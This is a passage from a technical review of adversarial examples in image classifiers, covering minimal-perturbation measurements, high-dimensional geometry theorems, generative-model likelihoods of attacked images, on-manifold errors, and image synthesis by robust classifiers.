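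They trained 192 networks, covering four architectures, four training or defence regimes, four sizes and three datasets. They attacked the networks using PGD with a budget large enough not to limit the attack, and stopped as soon as the label changed, so each result approximates the smallest change that works. They measured the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared change per pixel value, and recorded the MSE at which 90% of attacks succeeded. The L2 length of a change is √(n × MSE), where n is the number of pixel values. The table gives results for the most robust network at each size. Targeted figures are averaged over target classes, and the lengths are calculated from the published MSE.

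| Dataset | Side in pixels | Untargeted MSE (millionths) | Targeted MSE (millionths) | MSE ratio | Untargeted L2 length | Targeted L2 length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 64 | 667 | 2,550 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| VegSeed | 400 | 43 | 97 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Food-30 | 64 | 315 | 1,120 | 3.6 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Food-30 | 400 | 57 | 149 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| ResynthDB | 64 | 71 | 246 | 3.5 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
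| ResynthDB | 400 | 3.3 | 12.8 | 3.9 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The absolute gap in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank in larger images, by a factor of about 9 on Food-30, 18 on ResynthDB and 35 on VegSeed. On Food-30 at 64 pixels, an untargeted attack typically changed each value by 4.5 levels out of 255, and a targeted one by 8.5. At 400 pixels, the changes were 1.9 and 3.1 levels. Choosing the target therefore added about four levels of noise to the small images and just over one to the large ones, where people would probably not notice it.

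The ratio of targeted to untargeted MSE, however, stayed between 2.2 and 3.9 for every dataset and size. Because MSE is a squared quantity, targeted changes were about 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones. Reaching a chosen class region therefore remained considerably harder than leaving the original one. On Food-30, the extra L2 length grew with size, from 1.7 to 3.2. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that the overhead tends to diminish with size, which is true of the noise per pixel but not consistently of the ratio or the length.

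Comparing image sizes is harder when the most robust network differs between them. Food-30 gives the cleanest comparison because an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was the most robust network at every size. On ResynthDB, the most robust network at 400 pixels was instead one that compresses each picture as a JPEG and shrinks it to 224 pixels a side before classifying it. The researchers attribute irregular ratios there to numerical fluctuations in very small changes, but the different network could also be responsible.

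Having to reach a target class affected the size of the change more than which class was chosen. Changes toward the hardest class were 16% to 37% longer than the average targeted change. The researchers did not compare these lengths with the distances between natural images of the classes, so the results do not show whether a target that looks less like the original is harder to reach. Visual difference seems to be only one factor, since the classes in ResynthDB share the same prompts and differ mainly in the traces that each generator leaves.

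### Theorems about high-dimensional space

Several theorems suggest that small adversarial changes are unavoidable when images have many dimensions. They rely on concentration of measure, which means that in many high-dimensional spaces, almost every point is close to any set that fills at least half of the space.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, apply this to the cube of all possible images, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Suppose the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to a class. The rest of the cube fills at least half, so nearly all points inside the class region are close to the outside. The share of the cube that lies in the class region and more than an L2 distance ε from the outside is at most

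e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

At ε = 1.74, the length of the CIFAR-10 budget, this is about seven millionths of the cube. The exponent includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues.

But the cube consists almost entirely of static, and natural images could all lie in those seven millionths. To get from volume to images, the theorem multiplies by U, the highest density that the class distribution reaches anywhere, where a uniform distribution over the cube has density 1. The probability that a random image of the class is misclassified or has an adversarial example within ε is then at least

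1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

The bound is useful only if U is modest. If a class used half of the range in 18 of the 3,072 dimensions and the full range in the rest, U would be at least 2¹⁸ = 262,144, and the bound at ε = 1.74 would already be negative.

Real classes are far more confined than that. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed each class in a box aligned with the directions in which its images vary. For VegSeed at 32 pixels a side, the average box had a volume of e^(−0.80n), the same as an n-dimensional cube whose sides are 45% of the pixel range. At 96 pixels, the equivalent side was about 5%. For boxes this small, the theorem gives a guarantee only when the MSE exceeds about 0.25, while the changes that fooled networks were hundreds to millions of times smaller.

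The growth in confinement may be partly an artefact. VegSeed has only 300 pictures per class, which the researchers expanded to 30,000 by flipping, cropping and filtering them. At 96 pixels, the number of pictures barely exceeds the 27,648 dimensions, so the box would come out too thin in many directions. The 32-pixel result is less affected by this problem and is enough to make the bound useless. This removes the proof that adversarial examples are inevitable, but it doesn't show that they are avoidable, which would also require the classes to be well separated.

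Fawzi and colleagues avoid the density assumption by supposing that a smooth generator produces all images from a vector of d independent Gaussian numbers. If moving that vector by one unit changes the image by at most L, then a change of length 2L is enough to fool any classifier on more than 80% of images, provided no class has more than half of the probability. A typical image has a norm of about √d on the same scale, so the change is relatively small when d is large. For CIFAR-10, their bound implies that changes of up to 10% of the norm can fool a classifier on a quarter of images. The restricted changes they measured were 12 to 21 times smaller than the bound, so the theorem explains little of the observed vulnerability. Their assumption is also hard to reconcile with separated classes, because a smooth generator must produce intermediate images between classes.

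Dimension alone explains the size of the change poorly. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling the image's side length doubles the L2 length of the change needed to fool every possible classifier, so the noise per pixel stays the same. Their adversarially trained networks followed this rule, while ordinary ones became easier to fool as the digits grew. They also found that CIFAR-10, with 3,072 dimensions, was far more vulnerable than MNIST enlarged to 3,136 dimensions. They attribute this to CIFAR-10's more varied and complex images.

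The Food-30 networks did not follow the doubling rule, despite adversarial training. When the image side grew 6.25-fold, from 64 to 400 pixels, the length of the untargeted change grew only about 2.6-fold. Larger versions of photographs contain more real detail, unlike enlarged digits, so networks may learn to rely on fine patterns that faint changes can alter. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks are responsible.

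### Originals far from the training data

The distance to a wrong label also varies between originals. In *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) investigated whether unusual originals are easier to attack. They used Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, and trained a similar one on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. To measure how unusual a test image was, they converted images into network features and averaged the test image's distance to its five nearest training images, because direct density estimates worked badly with so many dimensions.

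In all three datasets, attacks within the training budget tended to succeed more often on images further from the training data. The trend was similar whether the features came from a robust network or an ordinary one. Adversarial training seems to protect images close to its training images more than those further away. The researchers use the term "blind spots" for these less protected regions, where people and the network both recognise the image but a small change still fools the network.

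They then deliberately made blind spots by reducing the contrast of MNIST digits and lightening the black background to grey. The network still labelled about 98% of the digits correctly. Attack success was 9.7% on the original digits, but 99.95% when the contrast was 70% of normal and the background was grey, even though the researchers reduced the budget in proportion to the contrast. With contrast at 90% and no grey added, reducing the budget lowered success from 75% to 15%.

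This experiment is weaker evidence about density than it seems. The altered digits were ten times as vulnerable as the originals, but hardly further from the training data by the researchers' own measure. Distance in feature space therefore cannot explain the increase. A network that had learned to rely on pure black backgrounds would fail in the same way.

*Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (2021) used a different definition of unusual images. It examined atypical CIFAR-100 images, which a network tends to classify correctly only if it has memorised them or a similar image. After adversarial training, networks of two architectures correctly labelled about 80% and 100% of atypical training images under attack. Accuracy on related atypical test images rose to nearly 40% without an attack, but robustness on those images hardly improved. This supports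 the idea that protection generalises poorly to rare images.

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) used synthetic images from a known process, so the researchers knew the true classes and the manifold exactly. Attacks became more than 90% less effective when the researchers added small perturbations to the training data or restricted the attack to the manifold. The images that remained vulnerable were closer to the true boundary between classes, and people also found them harder to classify. This suggests that when data is plentiful, an image's ambiguity may matter more than its rarity, although the researchers found this level of robustness harder to reach as the number of dimensions grew.

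Zhang, Chen and colleagues measured attack success and the size of the change, but did not have the resulting images rated for quality. If smaller changes preserve quality better, their findings are evidence against a simple link between low density and poor quality. An unusual original needs a smaller change, so its adversarial version should keep more of its look and content. Low density around the original is also distinct from low density around the altered image.

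### Fragile originals

Some original images are easy to attack because the classifier only barely classified them correctly. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) took the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that seven networks all labelled correctly. They attacked each image with three methods, allowing changes of up to 38 levels out of 255, and checked whether an image made to fool one network also fooled the others.

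They also applied random noise and contrast changes of the same maximum size. At least one network changed its label for 9,615 images, about half of the total. These fragile images were much easier to attack. PGD images made on a ResNet-50 fooled a VGG-16 for 51% of the fragile originals, compared with 15% of the rest. Originals whose altered versions fooled many networks also needed smaller changes, with a correlation of −0.67 between the number of successes and the L2 length of the change.

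The classifier's uncertainty predicted much of the variation in the size of the change. Ozbulak and colleagues divided the second-highest class probability by the highest, so a value near 1 means that the network almost assigned another label. For PGD, this ratio correlated at −0.64 with the L2 length of the change required. *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples* (2023) reports that different attacks rank images in almost the same order of difficulty, so fragility depends mainly on the image and the network rather than the attack.

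A fragile image is not necessarily rare. An ordinary photograph of a husky may be close to the boundary with malamutes, and a strange photograph of a fire engine may be far from any other class. Ozbulak and colleagues measured neither density nor visual quality, so their results link the size of the change to the classifier's boundary but do not show what role the data distribution plays.

Their results show that small comparisons of attacks can be unreliable, because the outcome depends on which images are sampled. They drew 10,000 random samples of 1,000 original images each, a common sample size in this research. Between the most and least favourable samples, the rate at which attacks carried over to other networks differed by up to 12.5 percentage points. The average L∞ change differed by up to 8 levels out of 255, which equals the entire budget usually allowed on CIFAR-10. Leaving out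 the most and least certain images reduced these differences to 7.6 points and about 3 levels.

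## How probable adversarial images are under models of natural images

Pixel distance doesn't show whether an altered image could still pass as a natural one. Generative models offer a more direct measure because they estimate how probable an image is. Adversarial images are usually improbable under these models. But classifiers also make errors on highly probable images, and the most probable images have poor visual quality.

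### Scoring an image with a generative model

A generative model is a probability distribution fitted to a collection of images. Training adjusts the model's weights to make those images as probable as possible. The fitted model then assigns a likelihood, its estimate of probability or density, to any image, including an altered one.

PixelCNN, a model from 2016, works through an image one colour value at a time, row by row. At each position, it computes a probability for each of the 256 possible levels from the values that came before. Multiplying the probabilities of the levels that actually occur gives the likelihood of the whole image:

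p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

The product p(x) is too small to read easily, so researchers usually report bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of values in the image. More probable images have lower scores. A model that gave all 256 levels the same probability would score every image at 8 bits per dimension.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a rise of only 0.01 bits per dimension makes it 2^30.7, or nearly two billion, times less probable. A faint alteration can therefore lower the likelihood by many orders of magnitude while barely changing the bits per dimension.

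### Attacked pictures under PixelCNN

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) trained a PixelCNN on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and used it to score images made to fool a ResNet classifier. They ran four attacks with a maximum change of 8 levels out of 255. FGSM takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, and BIM takes several smaller ones, much like PGD. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that fools the classifier. For comparison, they also tested random noise of the same maximum size.

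The changes were barely perceptible, but they systematically lowered the likelihood. The PixelCNN had no information about the attacks or the ResNet.

To judge a single image, Song and colleagues used a permutation test. They counted how many of the N training images had a likelihood no higher than the new image's, and called this number T. The p-value is

p = (T + 1) / (N + 1)

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so an image less probable than all of them gets a p-value of 1/50,001. If new images come from the same distribution as the training images, their p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The p-values of unaltered test images were spread almost evenly. Those of altered images were uneven, most clearly for random noise, FGSM and BIM. The unevenness was smaller but still noticeable for DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack.

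This ordering doesn't match how much each kind of image lowers the ResNet's accuracy. The next table shows its accuracy on the same kinds of images, without cleaning and with each of two methods that clean the image first.

| Alteration (budget 8) | ResNet alone | With feature squeezing | With PixelDefend |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 84% | 85% |
| Random noise | 87% | 82% | 83% |
| FGSM | 15% | 20% | 46% |
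| BIM | 0% | 0% | 46% |
| DeepFool | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 78% | 78% |

Random noise made images clearly improbable but lowered the ResNet's accuracy by only five percentage points. Carlini and Wagner's attack reduced accuracy to zero with images that were harder to tell from clean ones. Low likelihood is therefore not enough to cause an error, and the likelihood the PixelCNN assigns seems to depend mainly on the amount of noise.

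The last column gives some evidence that improbability still contributes to the errors. PixelDefend replaces each value in the attacked image, in PixelCNN's order, with the most probable level within 16 of it. The resulting image is more probable, and the ResNet often labels it correctly. However, feature squeezing works equally well against Carlini and Wagner's attack, although it only reduces the number of colour levels and smooths the picture. Feature squeezing uses no model of natural images, so removing faint noise must be enough against that attack. It fails completely against BIM, while PixelDefend recovers almost half of the labels.

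Song and colleagues also tried to attack PixelDefend and the classifier together, but the gradients vanished in the long purification step. This shows that the attack was difficult to run, but an image that fools both could still exist.

A PixelCNN's likelihood is only an estimate of the true density. To avoid this, Gal and Smith (2018), in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples*, generated images of digits whose density they could calculate. They trained a generator on MNIST that produces each digit from two numbers, defined a distribution over those numbers for the digits 0, 1 and 4, and drew 5,000 images. As they attacked an ordinary classifier, the average density of the images fell, and it was already low while the images still resembled the originals. But because their digits vary in only two ways and an attack can change 784 pixel values independently,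 almost any pixel change would have lowered the density.

### Unusual embeddings in vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a related test to larger networks called vision-language models, which learn from pictures and their captions. An encoder in such a model turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. The researchers attacked four models (two versions of CLIP, ALBEF and TCL) using ten-step attacks with a budget of 8 levels out of 255. They checked whether the embeddings of the attacked images lay where those of clean images usually do.

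Embeddings of clean images vary a lot in a few directions and very little in most others. With a CLIP model and photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet, attacked embeddings had more of their length than clean ones in the directions where clean embeddings vary little. Reconstructions from the ten main directions of the clean data were also less accurate for attacked embeddings. But the clean and attacked distributions differed most along the 20 directions in which clean embeddings vary most, so the attacks shifted common features as well as rare ones.

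One of the study's detectors measures the average distance from an image's embedding to its ten nearest neighbours in a random batch of clean images' embeddings. The table shows how well this separates attacked from clean images in Flickr30k, a collection of captioned photographs. The figures are AUC values, the chance that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one, so guessing would give 50%. In the last column, the attacker also tries to keep the detector's score low.

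| Model | Embedding under attack | Standard attack | Attack adapted to the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ResNet-50) | Image | 99.99% | 67.8% |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | Image | 100% | 61.2% |
| ALBEF | Image | 99.8% | 51.4% |
| ALBEF | Image and text combined | 54.8% | 49.8% |
| TCL | Image | 96.1% | 51.3% |
| TCL | Image and text combined | 32.9% | 50.6% |

The near-perfect figures are less surprising than they look, because an attack on the image embedding is designed to move it away from its original position, which is close to making its position unusual. ALBEF and TCL also compute a second embedding that combines image and text. When the attack targeted that one, the image embedding was hardly unusual by this measure, and in TCL it was even closer to clean embeddings than they were to each other. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues prove, under several assumptions, that attacked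 embeddings should be further from clean embeddings on average. But leaving a manifold doesn't always increase the average distance to the points on it. For example, the centre of a ring is off the ring but closer to the points on it than they are, on average, to each other.

A different detector, which estimates how many dimensions the data seem to have around an embedding, was better at detecting adapted attacks. On COCO, another captioned collection, its AUC stayed between 84% and 95%, although on Flickr30k it fell as low as 32% for one CLIP model. If the adapted images still mislead the encoder, attackers can often fool it while making the embeddings less unusual. The study measures where images lie in the networks' own embedding spaces, which is not the same as their density among natural images.

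### Errors in regions of high density

The off-manifold hypothesis holds that classifiers fail on adversarial examples because these examples lie off the manifold of training images. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) tested this hypothesis on a task with an exactly known data distribution. The data lie on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point belongs to. All points on the same sphere have the same density.

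The researchers trained a network on 50 million random points and found no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD, moving each point back onto its sphere after every step, and found errors on the spheres. The nearest error was on average 0.18 away from a random point on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

This closeness follows from concentration of measure. If a classifier mislabels a fraction μ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

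Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n

n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations from the mean below which a Gaussian has probability p. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is 5.2 / √500 ≈ 0.23. Most points must therefore be close to an error, even when errors are extremely rare and wherever the errors are.

Gal and Smith argue that adversarial examples come from the network rather than the data. They prove that an idealised classifier has none if it shares all the symmetries of the data and becomes uncertain far from its training examples. On the spheres, a classifier with built-in rotation symmetry would need only one training example from each. An ideal classifier could therefore avoid errors at high density, but ordinary training doesn't produce one. The spheres have a more serious limitation as a model of natural images. Each has 499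 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so nearly every direction runs along the data, whereas natural images probably vary in far fewer directions.

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) looked for similar errors in images. They rendered the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts with random shifts, rotations and distortions, so they knew the manifold here too. After an ordinary attack, they searched for the closest clean rendering of the same letter in the same font. It was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle.

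Random noise would also move an image off the manifold at nearly a right angle. On EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, Stutz and colleagues approximated the manifold near each image with 50 directions out of 784. A random change has on average only 50/784, or 6%, of its squared length in those directions. The right angle therefore shows that ordinary attacks change images without regard to the manifold, but not that they fool the classifier by leaving it.

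The researchers then restricted the attack to the manifold. For handwritten characters, clothing and faces, they approximated each class with a generator that turns a short code into an image, and changed the code instead of the pixels. Errors were considerably harder to find, but they existed in every dataset. In the resulting images, an 8 lost its tail or a pullover lost its collar, and there was no grain. Stutz and colleagues consider these ordinary generalisation errors, like the mistakes a classifier makes on new test images.

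*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) found that on-manifold attacks can succeed more often than ordinary ones. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier was 50.2% accurate under PGD, but only 8.5% accurate when the attack changed a generator's latent code. The comparison is uneven, because a small change to the code can produce a large change in the pixels.

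In a second experiment, Xiao and colleagues held the L2 length of the perturbation fixed and confined the attack either to the 500 directions in which images of a class vary most or to the 500 in which they vary least. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell to 12% when the attack used the most variable directions and to 22% when it used the least variable. But these are straight directions calculated from a whole class, and moving along one can easily produce an unnatural blend of several images, so this experiment, like the first, only approximates the true manifold.

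Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, rendered every image from a 3D model, so they did not have to approximate the data distribution. They drew camera and lighting settings from fixed ranges to make about 500,000 training images. Then, starting from correctly classified images, they searched for nearby settings within the same ranges that caused an error. For a ResNet-18, changing the camera caused an error in 71% of cases, with an average change of 1.8% of the range. Changing the lights caused an error in 42% of cases, with an average change of 6.5%. For three vision transformers, camera changes caused errors in about 85% of cases.

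These images are as realistic as any others in the dataset, so errors don't require a loss of image quality. The high success rates are partly due to weak classifiers, however. The ResNet-18 was only 75% accurate on new renderings of familiar objects, and the transformers were between 58% and 64% accurate. When a classifier gets a quarter or more of all images wrong, it isn't surprising to find an error close by. The same researchers also tested networks with over 99% accuracy on simple numerical data, and still found errors near almost every point until the training set became extremely large. The networks needed almost 100 times as much data to become robust with 100 dimensions as with 20.

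### What leaving the manifold explains

Norm-bounded attacks commonly move images off the manifold, but classifiers can also err on images that lie on it, and the random noise in the PixelDefend experiment shows that they can still classify images correctly after they leave it. Attacks commonly leave the manifold because nearly all directions in pixel space lead off it and because training examples do little to constrain a classifier there. This explanation fits the finding by Fawzi and colleagues that changes restricted to a generator's range had to be about 21 times as long as unrestricted ones to cause an error.

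How a perturbation looks also depends on its direction relative to the image manifold. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then restores it. They split PGD perturbations into a part along the manifold and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part was larger, looked like noise, and was almost enough to change the label by itself. The part along the manifold barely affected the classifier's output but changed the picture in a meaningful way. In one attack that changed the label from 8 to 2, this part began to open the loops of the 8.

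When Shamir and colleagues confined the attack to the manifold, it required much larger changes, and these resembled the target class. For example, a plane that the classifier then labelled "bird" had acquired a bird's colours and shorter wings. Changes therefore mainly reduce realism when they move off the manifold and fidelity when they move along it. This pattern was hard to see in ImageNet photographs because even the larger changes were too small to alter the picture noticeably.

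Their explanation is that training pulls the classifier's boundary close to the manifold and then makes shallow dents in it, so that each training image ends up on the correct side. A short step off the manifold then crosses the boundary. This seems to conflict with Xiao and colleagues' finding that the most-used directions are more vulnerable. However, their 500 directions make up a sixth of all CIFAR-10 dimensions, while an autoencoder's manifold typically has between a tenth and a hundredth as many dimensions as the image, so many of the 500 directions probably lead off it.

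### High likelihood for the wrong images

The most probable images under a model are not the best looking, so density doesn't measure quality. A model can assign higher density to images from a different dataset than to new images from the one it was trained on. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact densities, on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. New CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.46 bits per dimension under Glow, while the house numbers in SVHN, which it was not trained on, averaged 2.39. Fewer bits mean higher density, and over an image's 3,072 values the difference corresponds to a density about 10^994 times higher for SVHN.

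A Glow model trained on small pictures of clothing likewise gave higher likelihood to handwritten digits, at 1.83 bits against 2.96 for clothing (fewer bits mean higher likelihood). PixelCNN, the kind of model used in PixelDefend, showed the same pattern. The effect doesn't hold in reverse, since a model trained on house numbers did not give higher likelihood to CIFAR-10 pictures. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the effect partly to house numbers varying less than CIFAR-10 pictures.

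The photographs of house numbers are of good quality, so this result concerns what the images show rather than their quality. It also exposes a weakness in the permutation test, which gives a p-value of 1 to any image more probable than every training image and so passes it as ordinary. Song and colleagues acknowledge that PixelCNN easily detects changes that lower the likelihood, but not those that raise it.

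Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched directly for the most probable images. They ran a diffusion model's usual, partly random denoising up to a chosen point, then finished it with a rule that leads toward high density. On CIFAR-10, they compared the results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several stopping points, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

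The images looked worse than ordinary samples. If the researchers switched to the new rule while much noise remained, the images were blank. If they switched at a moderate noise level, the images looked like cartoons, although the training data contained none. If they switched when little noise remained, the images were blurry photographs.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred real photographs of faces to different degrees. Blurring always increased the likelihood, and stronger blurring increased it more. Across 1,344 sharp and blurred faces, the log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with how little information an image contained, measured by its PNG file size. The heavily blurred faces probably strengthened this correlation by widening the range of file sizes.

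Likelihood is linked to file size because an ideal compression method based on a model needs about −log₂ p(x) bits to store an image. An image has high likelihood when the model can predict most of its values, and a blank wall is easier to predict than a field of grass. Adversarial grain is also hard to predict, so it lowers the likelihood even when people can't see it. By the same reasoning, an attack that smoothed away detail could fool a classifier while making the image more probable.

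### The typical set

A model's most probable image can be unlike anything the model produces, because density measures probability per unit of volume. If CIFAR-10-sized images came from a Gaussian centred on uniform grey, with standard deviation σ for each of the d = 3,072 values, the density would be highest at the centre, so the plain grey image would be the most probable single image.

A draw from the Gaussian model almost always lies about σ√d ≈ 55σ from the centre, which is a plain grey picture. This distance varies by only about 0.7σ, so nearly all draws lie in a thin shell between 53σ and 58σ from the centre. The density in this shell is lower than at the centre by a factor of about e^(d/2), or 10^667, but a shell's volume grows with its radius to the power d − 1, which more than makes up for the lower density. The model therefore practically never produces the plain grey picture or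 anything close to it.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use this example to explain the typical set, which contains the images whose log density is close to the average for draws from the model. An image x belongs to it if

|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

H is the entropy, the average of −log p(x) over draws from p, and ε is a small tolerance. Of all the inputs the researchers tested on a model of clothing pictures, an all-black image had the highest density, but the model never generated one.

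Researchers replaced the one-sided test with one that rejects images whose likelihood is either too low or too high. This caught several of the foreign image collections that had received high likelihoods, but the results varied drastically between models for the same pair of collections. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) adds that the typical set is hard to define for distributions more complicated than the Gaussian.

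A typical likelihood doesn't guarantee good quality either, because the test reduces the whole image to one number. Blurring raises the likelihood and grain lowers it, so an image with both could have the same likelihood as a clean photograph.

### What remains of the claim about low density

The overlap argument assumes that good images rarely appear in low-density regions. If "low" means far below the maximum, this is false for models of natural images, because blurring a sharp photograph lowers its quality but greatly raises its density.

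The evidence better supports a weaker claim, that images with much lower density than almost all natural photographs are often of poor quality, usually because they contain noise. PixelCNN gave such low scores to few unaltered test images but to many with faint noise. Even this claim has exceptions, since a sharp photograph of gravel is hard to predict and may be less probable than a grainy photograph of a clear sky. The score also doesn't measure how bad an image looks, since Song and colleagues detected changes that people could barely perceive.

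An image's likelihood depends partly on the scene it shows. Comparing an altered image with its original partly controls for this, because both contain the same scene. A large fall in likelihood suggests added noise, and a large rise suggests lost detail. The change in likelihood doesn't measure how closely the altered image matches the original, since a picture of something else may be just as probable.

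## What images classifiers themselves accept: samples from ordinary and robust models

The overlap argument starts from the claim that robust classifiers can generate high-quality images of a class, so most of the images they assign to that class must show it. Researchers can test this by searching for images that a classifier confidently labels as the class, without requiring them to stay close to an original image. If the search finds recognisable pictures, the classifier does assign such pictures to the class, but they may still be only a small part of all the images it assigns there.

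### Climbing the class probability

The search is a targeted attack that starts from random noise or a rough average image instead of an original image. At each step, the researcher changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the target class's probability. After dozens or hundreds of steps, the classifier usually assigns that class a high probability, and the researcher examines the resulting image.

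Images sampled from an ordinary classifier usually look like noise, though handwritten digits are a partial exception. In the paper that introduced the victim distribution, Zhang and colleagues used Langevin sampling to draw MNIST images from it. An ordinary classifier produced blurred digit shapes, while an adversarially trained one produced clear digits. Ordinary training therefore captures some of what a digit looks like, at least for small grey images with simple shapes.

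### Photographs from a robust classifier

For colour photographs, the best-known results come from Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks with L2 budgets of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for ImageNet. To make a picture of class y, they drew a starting image x₀, called a seed, from a Gaussian with the same average and covariance as the training images of that class. They then used PGD to solve:

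minimise loss(x, y) subject to ‖x − x₀‖₂ ≤ ε

Sampling ran for 60 steps, with ε = 30 for CIFAR-10 and ε = 40 for ImageNet, and continued even after the classifier became confident. The images were varied and recognisable, even though the ImageNet classifier was only 45% accurate.

The seeds probably account for some of this realism, because they already have the typical colours and coarse layout of the class, which come from real photographs rather than the classifier. Two random CIFAR-10 pictures are about 20 apart, so a limit of 30 hardly restricts the search. The ImageNet limit of 40 is much tighter. If ImageNet's pixel values vary about as much as CIFAR-10's, two random 224 × 224 photographs are about √(2 × 0.25² × 150,528) ≈ 137 apart, so the final picture must keep much of its seed.

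Santurkar and colleagues measured quality with the Inception Score, where higher is better, and compared their images with those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time.

| Source of images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 |
| BigGAN | 9.2 | 233.1 |
| Robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier had a better Inception Score than BigGAN but a much worse Fréchet distance, at 36.0 against 7.4 (lower is better). Santurkar and colleagues explain that the classifier's pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too. The network that computes the Inception Score is therefore likely to label them very confidently, which raises the score. The Fréchet distance is better evidence here, and it suggests that the pictures as a set differ considerably from real photographs.

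The search can also start from a photograph of one class and change it into another. Santurkar and colleagues trained separate robust classifiers to distinguish horses from zebras, apples from oranges, and summer from winter landscapes. Eighty steps toward the other class changed colours and textures, such as by adding stripes to a horse. If people see the result as a zebra, it is no longer an adversarial example.

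For one of these classifiers, a horse–zebra network trained with an L∞ budget instead of an L2 one, the search did not turn zebras into plausible horses, apparently because the network associated horses with blue sky. A classifier can be robust to small changes and still rely on the background.

In another test, the researchers used a robust classifier to enlarge photographs that they had shrunk to an eighth of their size. The results looked much sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard enlargement method, particularly around the object, but their mean squared error against the true photographs was only about 5% lower.

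### The same effect without adversarial training

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect in classifiers made robust by randomized smoothing. Perceptually aligned gradients are input gradients that change an image in ways people recognise as features of the class. A smoothed classifier averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

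f̂(x) = E[f(x + z)]

Here f is the original network, and z is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Averaging makes it possible to guarantee that no change below a certain L2 length alters the label. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on noisy ImageNet photographs, smoothed it with σ = 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, and estimated each gradient from 20 noisy copies of the image.

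They then changed photographs by an L2 distance of up to 40 to raise the score of a target class. With an ordinary network, the photographs became grainy and showed no coherent features of the target. With the smoothed network and an adversarially trained one, the photographs came to resemble the target. The smoothed network also produced recognisable pictures from Gaussian seeds like those of Santurkar and colleagues, but the pictures often lacked overall coherence. A picture of a solar dish, for instance, contained several overlapping dishes.

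The images were more coherent at higher noise levels. At σ = 0.25, the search scattered features of the target across the image, while at σ = 1 it tended to produce a single object. Heavy noise hides fine detail, so a classifier that still works under it has to use larger structures.

Kaur and colleagues judged the images only by eye. They also raised the target class's logit instead of lowering the cross-entropy loss, because the results looked better. Still, the effect is unlikely to be specific to adversarial training, because smoothing is a different method.

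### How widely the class regions spread

Recognisable pictures from a few searches don't show what the rest of the class region contains. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure the whole region. For a class c and images with D pixel values, they define it as

{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

To sample the region, they start from uniform random noise and follow the gradient of log p(c | x), clipping pixel values to the allowed range, until the probability passes 0.9. They collect up to a million samples per class and estimate the samples' dimension in two ways.

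The participation ratio measures how many directions the samples vary in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along the samples' principal directions, it is

d_PR = (Σ λⱼ)² / Σ λⱼ²

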